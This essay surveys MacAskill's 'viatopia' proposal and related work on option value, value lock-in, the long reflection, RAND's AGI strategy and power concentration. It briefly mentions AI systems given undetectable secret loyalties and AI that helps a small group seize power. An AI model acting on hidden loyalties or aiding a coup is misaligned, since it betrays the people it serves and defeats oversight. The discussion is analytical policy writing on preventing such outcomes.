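The dangerous society has the best chance of reaching the best feasible future, but it is not a viatopia because its bad outcome is so bad. If the only alternative to the best feasible future is extinction, a society needs a 50 per cent chance of success to count as a viatopia. If the alternative is worth −1, it needs a 75 per cent chance, and at −10 it needs more than 95 per cent. People who think that vast suffering would be far worse than extinction should therefore put more effort into preventing such suffering than into improving the odds of a wonderful future.

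MacAskill estimates that today's world has an expected value of about 0.04 to 0.08, which would have to rise at least sixfold for the world to count as a viatopia.

But 0.5 isn't the right target for every plan. Suppose the world's expected value is 0.08 and a government has two options. One would certainly raise it to 0.2. The other has a 20 per cent chance of producing a viatopia worth 0.5 and otherwise changes nothing, for an average of about 0.16. The first plan is better, even though it can't produce a viatopia. Crossing 0.5 adds no extra value, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is as valuable as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

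### A decent society that nobody can change

The unchangeable society passes the test, but it isn't an intermediate state. Everyone in it might be safe and fairly happy while AI police enforce the founders' rules for ever. A later generation that discovered a much better way to live couldn't adopt it. The society's value will never rise above 0.6, whereas *Better Futures* counts a future as near-best only if it is worth at least 0.9.

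MacAskill has a partial answer. He counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so someone who cares how the society came about can value it less. In his example, a dictator seizes power and then carries out benevolent wishes, and a person could reasonably deny that any such future is near-best. If the results alone were worth 0.95 but the seizure of power halved their value, the total would be 0.475 and the society would fail. Someone could likewise value the unchangeable society less because its people have no say in their future.

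But this only changes the number that goes into the formula. A society that is still worth 0.6 after every such deduction passes, and someone who cares only about happiness may not deduct anything. A planner who wants a waystation has to add a separate condition, perhaps that later generations can still move to something much better. This condition can rule out a society that scores higher. By MacAskill's measure, the unchangeable society is better than the one that wasn't quite promising enough, though only the latter has any chance of a near-best future.

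For people who think we can't measure the value of futures in numbers, MacAskill suggests defining a viatopia as a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This version excludes the unchangeable society. It probably also excludes the promising one, since few people would call 60 per cent a very high probability. The two versions therefore classify half of the societies in the table differently, and a government that wrote "viatopia" into a treaty would have to specify which version it meant.

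One reader of the newsletter proposed a "viatopia 'all the way down'", a society that would always treat its idea of the good as provisional. The reader feared that a viatopia might otherwise settle on a narrow vision that only seemed excellent, but wasn't sure the proposal was coherent. It would rule out the AI police. But if it meant never acting on any answer, the society would gain little from keeping its options open.

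### How a wonderful future could fall short

The idea of viatopia matters most if near-best futures are a narrow target, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia*. If nearly every future in which humanity survived were close to the best, planners could concentrate on survival, and almost any safe society would be a viatopia.

They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances, war has ended, nature thrives and animals suffer very little. Yet its people could be making a terrible mistake, such as owning digital minds that ought to be free. If they gave those minds the vote instead, the minds might soon outnumber humans and control politics, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. People might also live in constant bliss without friendship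 or knowledge, which would be a great waste if those things matter for their own sake. Often, no option is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

People living in a society might not see what is wrong with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and that even the victims often didn't recognise them as wrong. People today disagree about what is wrong with the world, but many moral views imply that something is. Someone who cares about animals sees tens of billions of them living in misery on farms, while an opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year.

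A single mistake could matter a lot if the things that make a future good multiply rather than add. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02 because of the one very low score.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try a simple model in which each score is a random number between 0 and 1. For five scores, the table compares the results of multiplying them, as in their model, with the results of averaging them.

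| | Scores multiply | Scores average |
|---|---|---|
| **Average future** | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| **Best feasible future (99.99th percentile)** | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| **Average future as a share of the best feasible** | 5 per cent | 55 per cent |

If we multiply the scores, only about one future in 160 is worth half as much as the best feasible one. Averaging them instead would make an ordinary society a viatopia already, so it would need no special plan.

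To support multiplying the scores, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression. That person's wellbeing may be much closer to an ordinary person's than to that of someone living one of the best lives. This is plausible, but few people would say that the depression had destroyed 97 per cent of the life's value, as a score of 0.03 would imply. The scores may also not be independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to get other hard questions right. Good futures would then be more common than the model implies, and a plan that made people wiser could raise several scores at once.

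### Moral theories that are hard to satisfy

The width of the target also depends on which moral theory is right. One theory holds that twice as many flourishing lives are always twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting on Earth could affect, so on this theory an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve a 20-billionth of what was possible. The theory therefore implies that a one in a billion chance of filling all those galaxies with flourishing lives, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed paradise in ours, which many people will see as a reason to reject it.

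Other theories put a ceiling on how good a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of these are hard to satisfy too. Some add up good and bad things separately. Suppose one star system's worth of good things gets a future more than halfway to the ceiling, and the same amount of bad things does equal harm. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would then lose more than half its value if one part in 10²² of it were bad.

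A near-best future is easy to reach if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then a tiny change in the balance could turn a worthless universe into a nearly perfect one, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe. They conclude that only a narrow range of theories makes a near-best future easy to reach. But those theories could still be likely to be true, since one of them could be more plausible than a dozen theories under which it would be right to risk paradise on a gamble.

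Most people would probably take a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 60 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. If they do so because they think the guaranteed future is better, it is worth more than 0.6 to them on the *Better Futures* scale and passes the test for a viatopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They add that some people may refuse the gamble because they think it wrong to risk everyone's lives, not because they value the guaranteed future more.

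In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, someone divides their confidence equally among three theories. Common-sense utopia has a value of 0.0001 on one theory and 0.8 on each of the other two. The average is 0.53, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia just passes. If the person had left out one of the theories that value it at 0.8, the average would have been 0.40 and it would have failed. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this way of averaging theories is arbitrary, and the methods they prefer give more weight to theories with no upper limit on value.

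A post in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the present, so a low score doesn't mean that a future is bleak.

### Reaching a narrow target by trade

People often hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Engineers build aircraft, for example, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine. But in *Convergence and Compromise*, another essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what the best future is, even with superintelligent advisers. They think a near-best future is more likely to come from trade between groups with different aims.

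Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. If the majority got the Milky Way and the small group got all the other galaxies, each would have nearly everything it wanted. This works because the majority cares little about distant galaxies. Two groups that wanted to fill every galaxy with different things would have much less to offer each other.

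The ability to trade is on MacAskill's list of societal primary goods, but it helps only if people can't easily make threats. A group that doesn't mind suffering could demand resources from people who do by threatening to create a lot of it. Suppose groups use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats, and each unit of suffering counts a hundred times as much as a unit of happiness. Even if everyone else uses the other 99 per cent perfectly, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction, counted as zero.

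### Whether a viatopia is easier to describe than a utopia

The day after the Forethought essay came out, David Mathers asked in a comment why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. If they are just as bad at it, he wrote, switching to viatopia is useless or even counterproductive.

A waystation can be easier to agree on than a final destination. South Africa's negotiators didn't have to settle every dispute about the permanent constitution, only who would write it and within what limits. But people can also design waystations badly. The Americans who wrote the 1787 constitution sensibly allowed for their own mistakes by letting later generations amend it. They also forbade Congress to ban the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that rule until then. Slavery ended nationwide only in 1865, after a civil war. A planner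 who asks for stable arrangements, as MacAskill does, could likewise protect a terrible mistake.

*Better Futures* gives another reason why agreement on a waystation might not last. People with different ideals agree about health and wealth because these help with almost any aim. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that agreement to break down once technology has supplied plenty of both and people turn to their final aims. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement would both like to cure malaria, but they might want to redesign the human mind in opposite ways. Their agreement could still be enough to get them to a viatopia, provided that neither started the redesign before they reached it.

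Mathers's objection is strongest against the formula. To know whether a society's expected value is 0.45 or 0.55, a planner would have to know what the best futures contain and how likely each one is, which is harder than describing a single utopia. Comparing two policies is much easier. If they differ only in how likely they make a nuclear war, people with nearly any moral view will prefer the safer one. Planners can therefore use MacAskill's list to choose between policies, but they have reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims that society has become a viatopia.

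### A world with one ruler

Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. This is a serious omission, because a single ruler who controlled all advanced AI could provide all five societal primary goods by making the world rich, scientifically advanced, peaceful, full of trade and safe from catastrophe. The steering conditions would exclude a ruler who banned debate, but they might not exclude one who let people debate and then ignored them. The stability condition might even help such a ruler stay in power.

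Elsewhere, in *Better Futures*, MacAskill names reducing the risk that a few people gain too much power as a promising area of work. The smaller the group in charge, the less likely it is to include anyone with the right moral views. If one person in a hundred holds those views, ten rulers picked at random would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one, while a thousand would almost certainly include several. Real rulers aren't a random sample, and people who hold the right views also need enough power to bargain with everyone else.

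In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a global dictator with superintelligent advisers might ask them only how to get more of what the dictator already wanted, or might learn what was right and not care. They are less hopeful than a surprising number of people who read drafts of the paper, who thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

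MacAskill came closer to a definition in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. When discussing what goals to give an AI, he suggested a world in which power is broadly distributed, AIs are not in charge and people are able to reflect. But power can also be too widely spread. If anyone could use an AI to design a deadly virus, the risk of catastrophe would be too high for a viatopia, so it would have to deny most people some abilities without giving a few people control of everything else.

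MacAskill's January 2026 essay gives no figures for how much abundance a viatopia needs or how low its risk of catastrophe must be. In it, he promised later essays on what a viatopia might look like in practice. Forethought's page *William MacAskill*, which lists his articles up to 24 April, has no second essay with viatopia in its title, but it includes articles on particular institutions, such as an international project to develop AGI and a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, which his colleague Stefan Torges wrote for Forethought's newsletter in November, discusses the danger Mathers had raised.

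## Keeping options open and deciding when to close them

MacAskill wants a viatopia to leave a wide variety of futures possible, but a society that waits to choose among them goes without whatever it could have had by acting. In the 1970s, economists worked out when waiting is worth that loss.

### What a delay can buy

The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. In each of two periods, a planner must decide whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. Development is permanent. In the first period, the planner doesn't know what the land will be worth in the second, either preserved or developed, but will know by the time the second period begins.

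A planner who develops now has nothing left to decide. One who preserves can look at the facts later and then pick the better use. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, missed this advantage because they replaced the uncertain benefits with their averages and chose as if they would learn nothing. If *P* and *D* are the second-period benefits of preserved and developed land, the advantage is

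E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

where E is the expected value and max means the larger of the two. The first term is what the planner expects from learning and then choosing, and the second is what the planner expects from choosing on the averages. The difference can't be negative, because someone who has learned the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them. Fisher calls this difference option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who enjoys gambling should be willing to pay for it.

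Suppose a council must choose whether to develop a valley or preserve it. Development will turn out to be worth 100 or 0, with equal chance, and preservation is worth 40. Developing now has an expected value of 50, so the council would develop if it had to decide today. If it waits until it knows the truth, it will develop in the good case for 100 and preserve in the bad case for 40, which gives an expected value of 70. The option value is the difference, 20, and the council should wait if the delay loses less than 20 in value.

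The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, names three necessary conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more. The chance to learn is the easiest to forget. If the council learns nothing more about the valley over the next ten years, it will have lost that time and still face the same choice between 50 and 40.

Irreversibility is hard to define. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. Yet few people would go to great lengths to prevent a trivial loss, such as a wasted afternoon. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and adds that delay often reduces the benefits of acting or misses the chance to act. Waiting can also do permanent harm and close off options, for example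 when a patient dies while a regulator is still studying a new drug.

### Later decision-makers who choose badly

The figure of 70 assumes that whoever decides later will choose rightly. Suppose they do so only with probability *q*. In the good case they get 100 if they choose rightly and 40 if they don't. In the bad case they get 40 or 0. The expected value of waiting is the average of the two cases:

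½[100*q* + 40(1 − *q*)] + ½[40*q*] = 20 + 50*q*

This beats the 50 from developing now only if *q* is above 0.6. If the delay also lowers the expected value by 10, *q* has to be above 0.8. The value of keeping options open depends on how well people later choose among them, so a planner who postpones a decision should have some reason to think that the next people to face it will decide well.

One common argument for preventing human extinction is that people can always choose to end civilisation later if it turns out to do more harm than good. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* replies that people in a truly terrible future are unlikely to have the will or the ability to stop it, or the future wouldn't be so terrible. The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents.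 Wise and unselfish people might use the option well, but they would probably have produced a fairly good future without it.

One commenter on the post thought the argument works best when the person making it will also make the later choice, since humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what that person would want. Another commenter fairly objected to the title, because a weak argument about extinction doesn't discredit keeping options open in general. Postponing a treaty by five years, for example, leaves the decision to people much like those who postponed it, so we can judge how well they are likely to choose.

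Bad options can also appear during a delay. Suppose the same numbers apply to a choice about AI, and the later decision-makers are sure to choose rightly unless a dictator seizes power during the delay, which would lead to an outcome worth −200. If the chance of this is *p*, waiting is worth 70 − 270*p*, which is worse than committing now when *p* is above about 7 per cent.

### Preventing autocracy

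In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists four ways to keep options open. He hasn't vetted the essay's ideas deeply and expects many of them to be misguided or even harmful.

The first is to prevent autocracy after AGI. This protects nearly every other option, since a ruler who controlled the most capable AI could close any of them. In the past, coups needed the cooperation of soldiers. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that machines loyal to the plotters might have followed. MacAskill draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who also worry about AI systems with undetectable secret loyalties, and about a small group getting sole access to the best tools for hacking, strategy and weapons design.

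He suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting what even a company's senior executives can access. These measures make armed forces slower and more expensive to run. The AI also has to judge which orders are lawful, perhaps during a crisis when the courts disagree.

The drawbacks may be larger abroad. To stop autocracies from dominating the world, MacAskill would consider speeding up AI development in democracies or slowing it elsewhere through export controls. He accepts that such steps could contribute to an arms race, which would leave everyone less time to make decisions.

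### Leaving space unclaimed

The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. MacAskill fears that the first country or company to capture much of it could outgrow all the others without attacking them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that the first owner of a star system could keep it indefinitely if settled systems are much easier to defend than to attack. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the sun's output.

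He therefore proposes delaying large-scale settlement and mining until people have worked out who should own what. Countries could ban certain uses of space, or require one another's approval before anyone claims resources there. They could agree to rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. Countries would give up almost nothing by agreeing today, when nobody could break the rules. He thinks a new treaty could include a clause on travel beyond the solar system without much resistance.

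The rule would have far greater drawbacks once it took effect. People would go without energy and materials they could use, and a country that cheated might gain a permanent advantage, so the others would need a way to detect cheating. How much delay is tolerable depends on its purpose. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes MacAskill as saying that it would be worthwhile to spend many centuries on reflection before humanity spread across the stars. People who died during those centuries for lack of something that space could have supplied might disagree.

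### Agreements that expire

MacAskill's third measure is to make major new laws and institutions explicitly temporary, so that they lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living generation. MacAskill adds that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computing, since AI might do a great deal of thinking in one calendar year. He gives Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a successful example. Its founders began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project when they knew the terms were temporary.

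Temporary rules are easier to correct, but they are harder to rely on, and good protections expire along with mistakes. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and in 2004 the ban lapsed without a vote to repeal it. Jefferson's proposal that all laws expire after 19 years would have ended the Bill of Rights in the same way. MacAskill recommends temporary rules especially where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems. But an AI that could suffer might lose protection it still needed when the rule expired.

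Expiry dates also fail if the people in power control the renewal. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament for four years. By 1937 every member owed his seat to the Nazis, and parliament renewed this power. It did so again in 1939, and in 1943 Hitler extended the power by decree. MacAskill calls this kind of process "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

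MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, hopes the same process can work in a good direction. The country leading in AI might pause its most advanced work for a month. Its leaders might then see that they needed another month, and then several more, and they would make each decision with better information than anyone has today. They could also convene delegates from every country to write a constitution that would last a year and then be renegotiated.

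Jacob Watts, a commenter, objected that constitutions with longer and longer terms would themselves be a gradual slide into lock-in. He also noted that a ruler who wants power has the same motive to extend it every time, whereas people who pause to think may change their minds, so it is less clear why each pause should lead to a longer one. Another commenter, OscarD, worried that people who favour faster progress would oppose even a one-month pause once they heard what its supporters hoped it would become. Requiring a fresh vote for each renewal and allowing no term to be longer than the last would reduce both the risk of lock-in and this opposition, though a pause that lapses by default may lapse at a dangerous moment.

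### Slowing the intelligence explosion

The intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Slowing it would postpone many decisions at once, including those about space and AI rights, and give institutions time to react. MacAskill suggests testing the safety of any AI that companies use to develop AI, keeping humans in charge of key steps, and setting international limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year. A leading country could also decline to pool its companies' computers, since he thinks pooling them would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power.

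Rivals have a reason to cheat on any such agreement. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year if both go slowly and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single year, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. But suppose they face the same choice every year, and both race forever after either one cheats. Compared with going slowly, a country that cheats gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Going slowly is then better if each year is more than 50 per cent likely to be followed by another.

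MacAskill thinks the real situation is more like the repeated game, because spies would soon discover a secret attempt to race ahead and most leaders would dislike an economy that doubled every six months. But if a country could win the race outright by cheating for one year, it would not have to fear retaliation in later years. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyses the race as a series of games and finds that cumulative dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Countries may have to see those dangers clearly before they act on them.

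Slowing down also delays whatever good AI would do, and it can undermine the first measure. One of MacAskill's methods is to give a single country or project a long enough lead to stop and think. He admits that this could produce a single extremely powerful entity and make autocracy more likely, and he prefers versions that spread power across several companies or a coalition of democracies. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) goes further in spreading power. Its plan delays superintelligence until 2040, but makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Sharing the research would make it harder for one company to dominate, but would also give anyone who broke the agreement a better starting point.

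### Options for one country

A strategy of keeping options open can serve one country at the expense of others. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed one for the United States called "Freedom of Action". According to Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder writing in his newsletter *Import AI 473*, RAND reasons that nobody knows how the approach to superintelligence will go, so the government should spend money now to be able to choose later.

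RAND sets out seven strategies that the government might eventually need. It could suppress its rivals, develop superintelligence jointly with China, rely on voluntary commitments or leave safety to markets. It could also seek a verified global halt, or stop its own most advanced work and destroy foreign programmes if necessary. As a last resort, it could build hardened settlements where some people might survive and keep control over their lives.

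The best choice depends on five things that RAND considers uncertain:

- how close AI is to being too dangerous to build;
- whether humans and AI can coexist stably;
- whether countries can agree to hold back;
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead;
- whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme by controlling technology.

Trying to dominate makes little sense if no country can gain a decisive lead. If countries can't agree to hold back, a halt would require force.

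This applies Arrow and Fisher's reasoning to a government. RAND recommends that the government fund safety research, AI monitoring at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, modernised security agencies and emergency plans. Clark thinks current US policy mostly resembles the strategy of leaving safety to markets, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

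The strategy's stated purpose is to secure "U.S. geopolitical advantage" and to ensure humanity's survival "with agency". Some preparations serve both aims, such as a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing, which would help any country that wanted a treaty. But being able to destroy foreign AI programmes keeps an option open for Washington by closing one for every other country. It may also make other countries less willing to develop AI jointly with the United States, another option RAND wants to preserve.

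Something similar happened with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but meant to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. They never agreed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own. The Soviet Union might have rejected any plan that included inspections, but the United States gave it an easy reason to refuse by holding on to its bombs.

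RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* describes the conflict of duties behind such choices. It uses Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that come from a particular person's role or commitments. An American president has both kinds, and Nagel thought reasoning could not remove the tension between them. A president may therefore be right to put Americans' options first, but should not describe the result as keeping humanity's options open.

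Self-interest narrows the gap somewhat, because a country that frightens its rivals into attacking loses its own options too. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want a society in which people and AI can live together, and argue that building one requires enough stability among competing powers. MacAskill obscures the same problem on a larger scale by using "we" without saying who is included, as a reader of Forethought's newsletter complained. For every option a plan preserves, a planner can ask who will be able to use it and who will lose an option as a result.

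### Closing one option to save the rest

Nobody can keep every option open. If anyone is free to seize power or release an engineered virus, someone may eventually do it and take away everyone else's choices. A rough rule is to close an option if using it would let one group permanently close most of the others.

The danger is that a government will apply this rule to its opponents. West Germany's constitution of 1949 allows its highest court to ban parties that try to abolish democracy. In 1956 the court banned the Communist Party, which had won about 2 per cent of the vote at the previous election. In 2017 it found that a far-right party wanted to overthrow the democratic order, but refused to ban it because the party was too weak to have a realistic chance of succeeding. The later standard is better for keeping options open because it blocks serious attempts to seize power without suppressing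 unpopular opinions, though a court that waits for a party to become strong may wait too long.

The same constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or human dignity. It also forbids abolishing the division of the country into states, although a society could be free without that division.

AI could make such protections far more durable. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution:

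1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It gives that AGI authority over the police and the army, which by then consist largely of machines.
3. It stores copies in many places so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted from it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that institutions of this kind could pursue fixed values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They define a feature of society as locked in when uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply. By that definition, a viatopia that makes tyranny impossible has locked in a feature of society, even if the purpose was to leave everything else undecided. MacAskill also notes that people with any set of values can find reasons to lock something in. Neither a democrat nor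 a fascist, for example, would want to risk the other's system later replacing their own.

A society can limit the damage by protecting the way people make decisions instead of the decisions themselves, and by making change slow instead of impossible. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same change twice, with a general election in between. This prevents a sudden majority from overturning everything, while allowing a lasting one to correct mistakes. But people can also abuse each chance to correct the rules. Suppose people must renew the protection against tyranny every 20 years, and each renewal carries a 1 per cent risk that somebody uses it to seize power. The protection has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving 50 renewals over a thousand years. A machine that enforced the original rules for ever might avoid that risk, but would keep every error the founders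 made. The choice between renewal and permanent enforcement depends on whether the founders' successors or the founders' own mistakes pose the greater danger.

### Staying open for ever

The newsletter reader who wanted a viatopia "all the way down" would never let society settle on a final answer. If this means never making an irreversible choice, it can lead to a worse result, as in the valley example. A council that always waits gets the 40 from preserving the valley, which is less than the 50 it could have had by developing at once.

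The reader may have meant, more modestly, that society should act on its best answers while remaining willing to revise them. This works well for school curricula and tax rates, but less well for creating a trillion digital minds, since people who later decided that was a mistake could not simply delete them.

For decisions like that, a planner needs a way to tell when to stop waiting. Suppose each year of delay loses the council 2 units of value, and in any year it has a chance *h* of discovering what development is worth. Discovering the truth raises the expected value from 50 to 70, so another year of study is worth 20*h*. The council should keep studying as long as *h* is above 10 per cent, and decide once *h* falls below that. It might mistake a lull in discoveries for the end of what there is to learn, so the more permanent the choice, the longer it should be willing to study without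 results.

Staying open also carries a risk that doesn't appear in the valley. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, asks whether good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones. Suppose one group spends all its resources on expanding and grows by 3 per cent a year, while another spends some on art and care for the elderly and grows by 2 per cent. If they start at the same size, the first will be about 19 times as large after 300 years. Nobody would have chosen that result, and by then the second group might be too weak to change it. A society that wants to stay open would have to limit this kind of growth, so even a permanent viatopia would need at least one settled rule.

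## Choosing who decides, and by what process

Even a single settled rule needs people to write and enforce it. Kelly, Drexler and MacAskill all leave the choice of destination to people who come later: customers judging next year's products, governments dividing the gains from AI, or the citizens of a viatopia. These people could choose in at least five ways. In one they argue until they agree, in three they move to a community they like better, and in the fifth they buy what they want.

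### Ten thousand years of argument

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes the long reflection as the second of three stages. Humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then works out what it wants, and only afterwards takes irreversible steps such as redesigning human biology. MacAskill had described the idea in earlier interviews, collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with AI systems supplying arguments and people judging them. He thought it would be reckless to tell the AI to find out what is right and then do it.

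MacAskill reckoned that the Earth has up to a billion years left, so a delay of 10,000 years would be short by comparison. It would take up the same fraction of that time as 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career, and few people would begrudge spending 48 minutes on choosing a career. But this comparison treats humanity as one very long-lived person, while the people living through the delay might have lives of ordinary length.

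The main rule is that nobody may take an irreversible step until people have thought it through. In a discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, Ord said he would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. He doesn't want a formal structure for the debate, because philosophy, politics and religion made progress over three thousand years without one, and a formal structure might trap people in a mistake. He suggested in *The Precipice* that enforcement might need only the minimum of binding international limits that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

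It is harder to say how anyone would notice that a debate about values had gone wrong. Ord expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to see and avoid them. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with plenty of time would reach the same answer, and said that if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that a correct answer exists. Planners could turn this into a test by running several debates separately and comparing the conclusions. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the order in which people learn things affects what they believe, so the groups should start with different books. Their agreement would also be very weak evidence if they all consulted the same AI.

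Planners would also have to say when the reflection takes place. Ord meant it to come before superintelligence, and believes MacAskill did too, because people can reflect without taking the risk of building one. They could use narrower tools, such as programs that check proofs. But MacAskill's 2026 essay for Forethought is about society after superintelligence, and he says in a note that the reflection might then take few calendar years. Reflecting first would require somebody to stop every country from building superintelligence. If the reflection came afterward, people would be debating while living among minds that can argue far better than they can.

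### Whether reflection needs a world government

Robin Hanson attacked the idea in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that irreversible change is common, because many small choices reinforce one another and within a few decades add up to something extremely hard to reverse. For example, nobody decided that people should need a phone to use a bank. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more control than preventing a few disasters, enough that Hanson thinks it should be called "world government". People would then grow up in a static society and come to think it proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, perhaps for ever.

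Poland had a veto of this kind. From 1652 a single member of its parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed members to use the veto. By the time parliament abolished it in 1791, Poland was too weak to resist its neighbours, who divided up the last of the country in 1795.

Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a straw man, since neither he nor MacAskill had proposed to ban all new technology until the reflection was over. This answers the charge of stifling ordinary change, but it does less to answer the one about world government, because even a ban on superintelligence alone would need inspectors in every country and somebody able to act on what they found. A pause in one country lasts only as long as stronger outsiders allow it. In the 1630s, Japan's rulers forbade their people to travel abroad and severely restricted foreign trade, and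 kept this up for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853.

In a later review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson added that a central power strong enough to protect the debate could also freeze everyone's values. He doubted that expert deliberation had done much to change values in the past.

Critics have also called the plan circular. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, Hanson and Felix Stocker argue that making the world that safe would already require irreversible decisions about space, government and human enhancement, which are the decisions the reflection is meant to settle. The seriousness of this objection depends on the danger. A treaty against engineered viruses would commit humanity to very little, but a world police force armed with AI might determine who rules for a long time.

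### Whether people can reflect well

Dai doubts that the problem is a lack of time. In a comment on MacAskill's essay for Forethought, Dai objected to the hope that better arguments will win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai also thinks that the vast majority of people lack both the ability and a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI will probably make matters worse or not help enough. Dai thinks the solution would have to be a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

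People don't need that much agreement for most decisions. Jurors can reach a verdict even if each found a different witness convincing. A court can also release someone who was wrongly convicted, but nobody could reverse a decision to fill the galaxies with one kind of mind. Dai's objection is therefore strongest for the permanent decisions that Ord and MacAskill designed the long reflection for.

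In the 2026 post, Dai lists eight human flaws and proposes a "Long Self-Correction" to deal with them before anyone builds superintelligence. The flaws include being overconfident about one's own philosophy and being easily misled by flattery or plausible arguments. Ord largely agreed and regarded the correction as part of the long reflection, though he wasn't sure what it would mean to say that humans are bad at philosophy. Another commenter thought that the main obstacle was the inability of large groups to act together, and that more reflection would not fix this.

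Both Ord and Dai base their hopes on humanity's moral progress so far, which Dai calls mysterious. That is a weak foundation, because if the causes of the progress are unknown, nobody can tell which conditions to preserve. People also judge the past by their current values, so almost any path that led to those values would look like progress to them.

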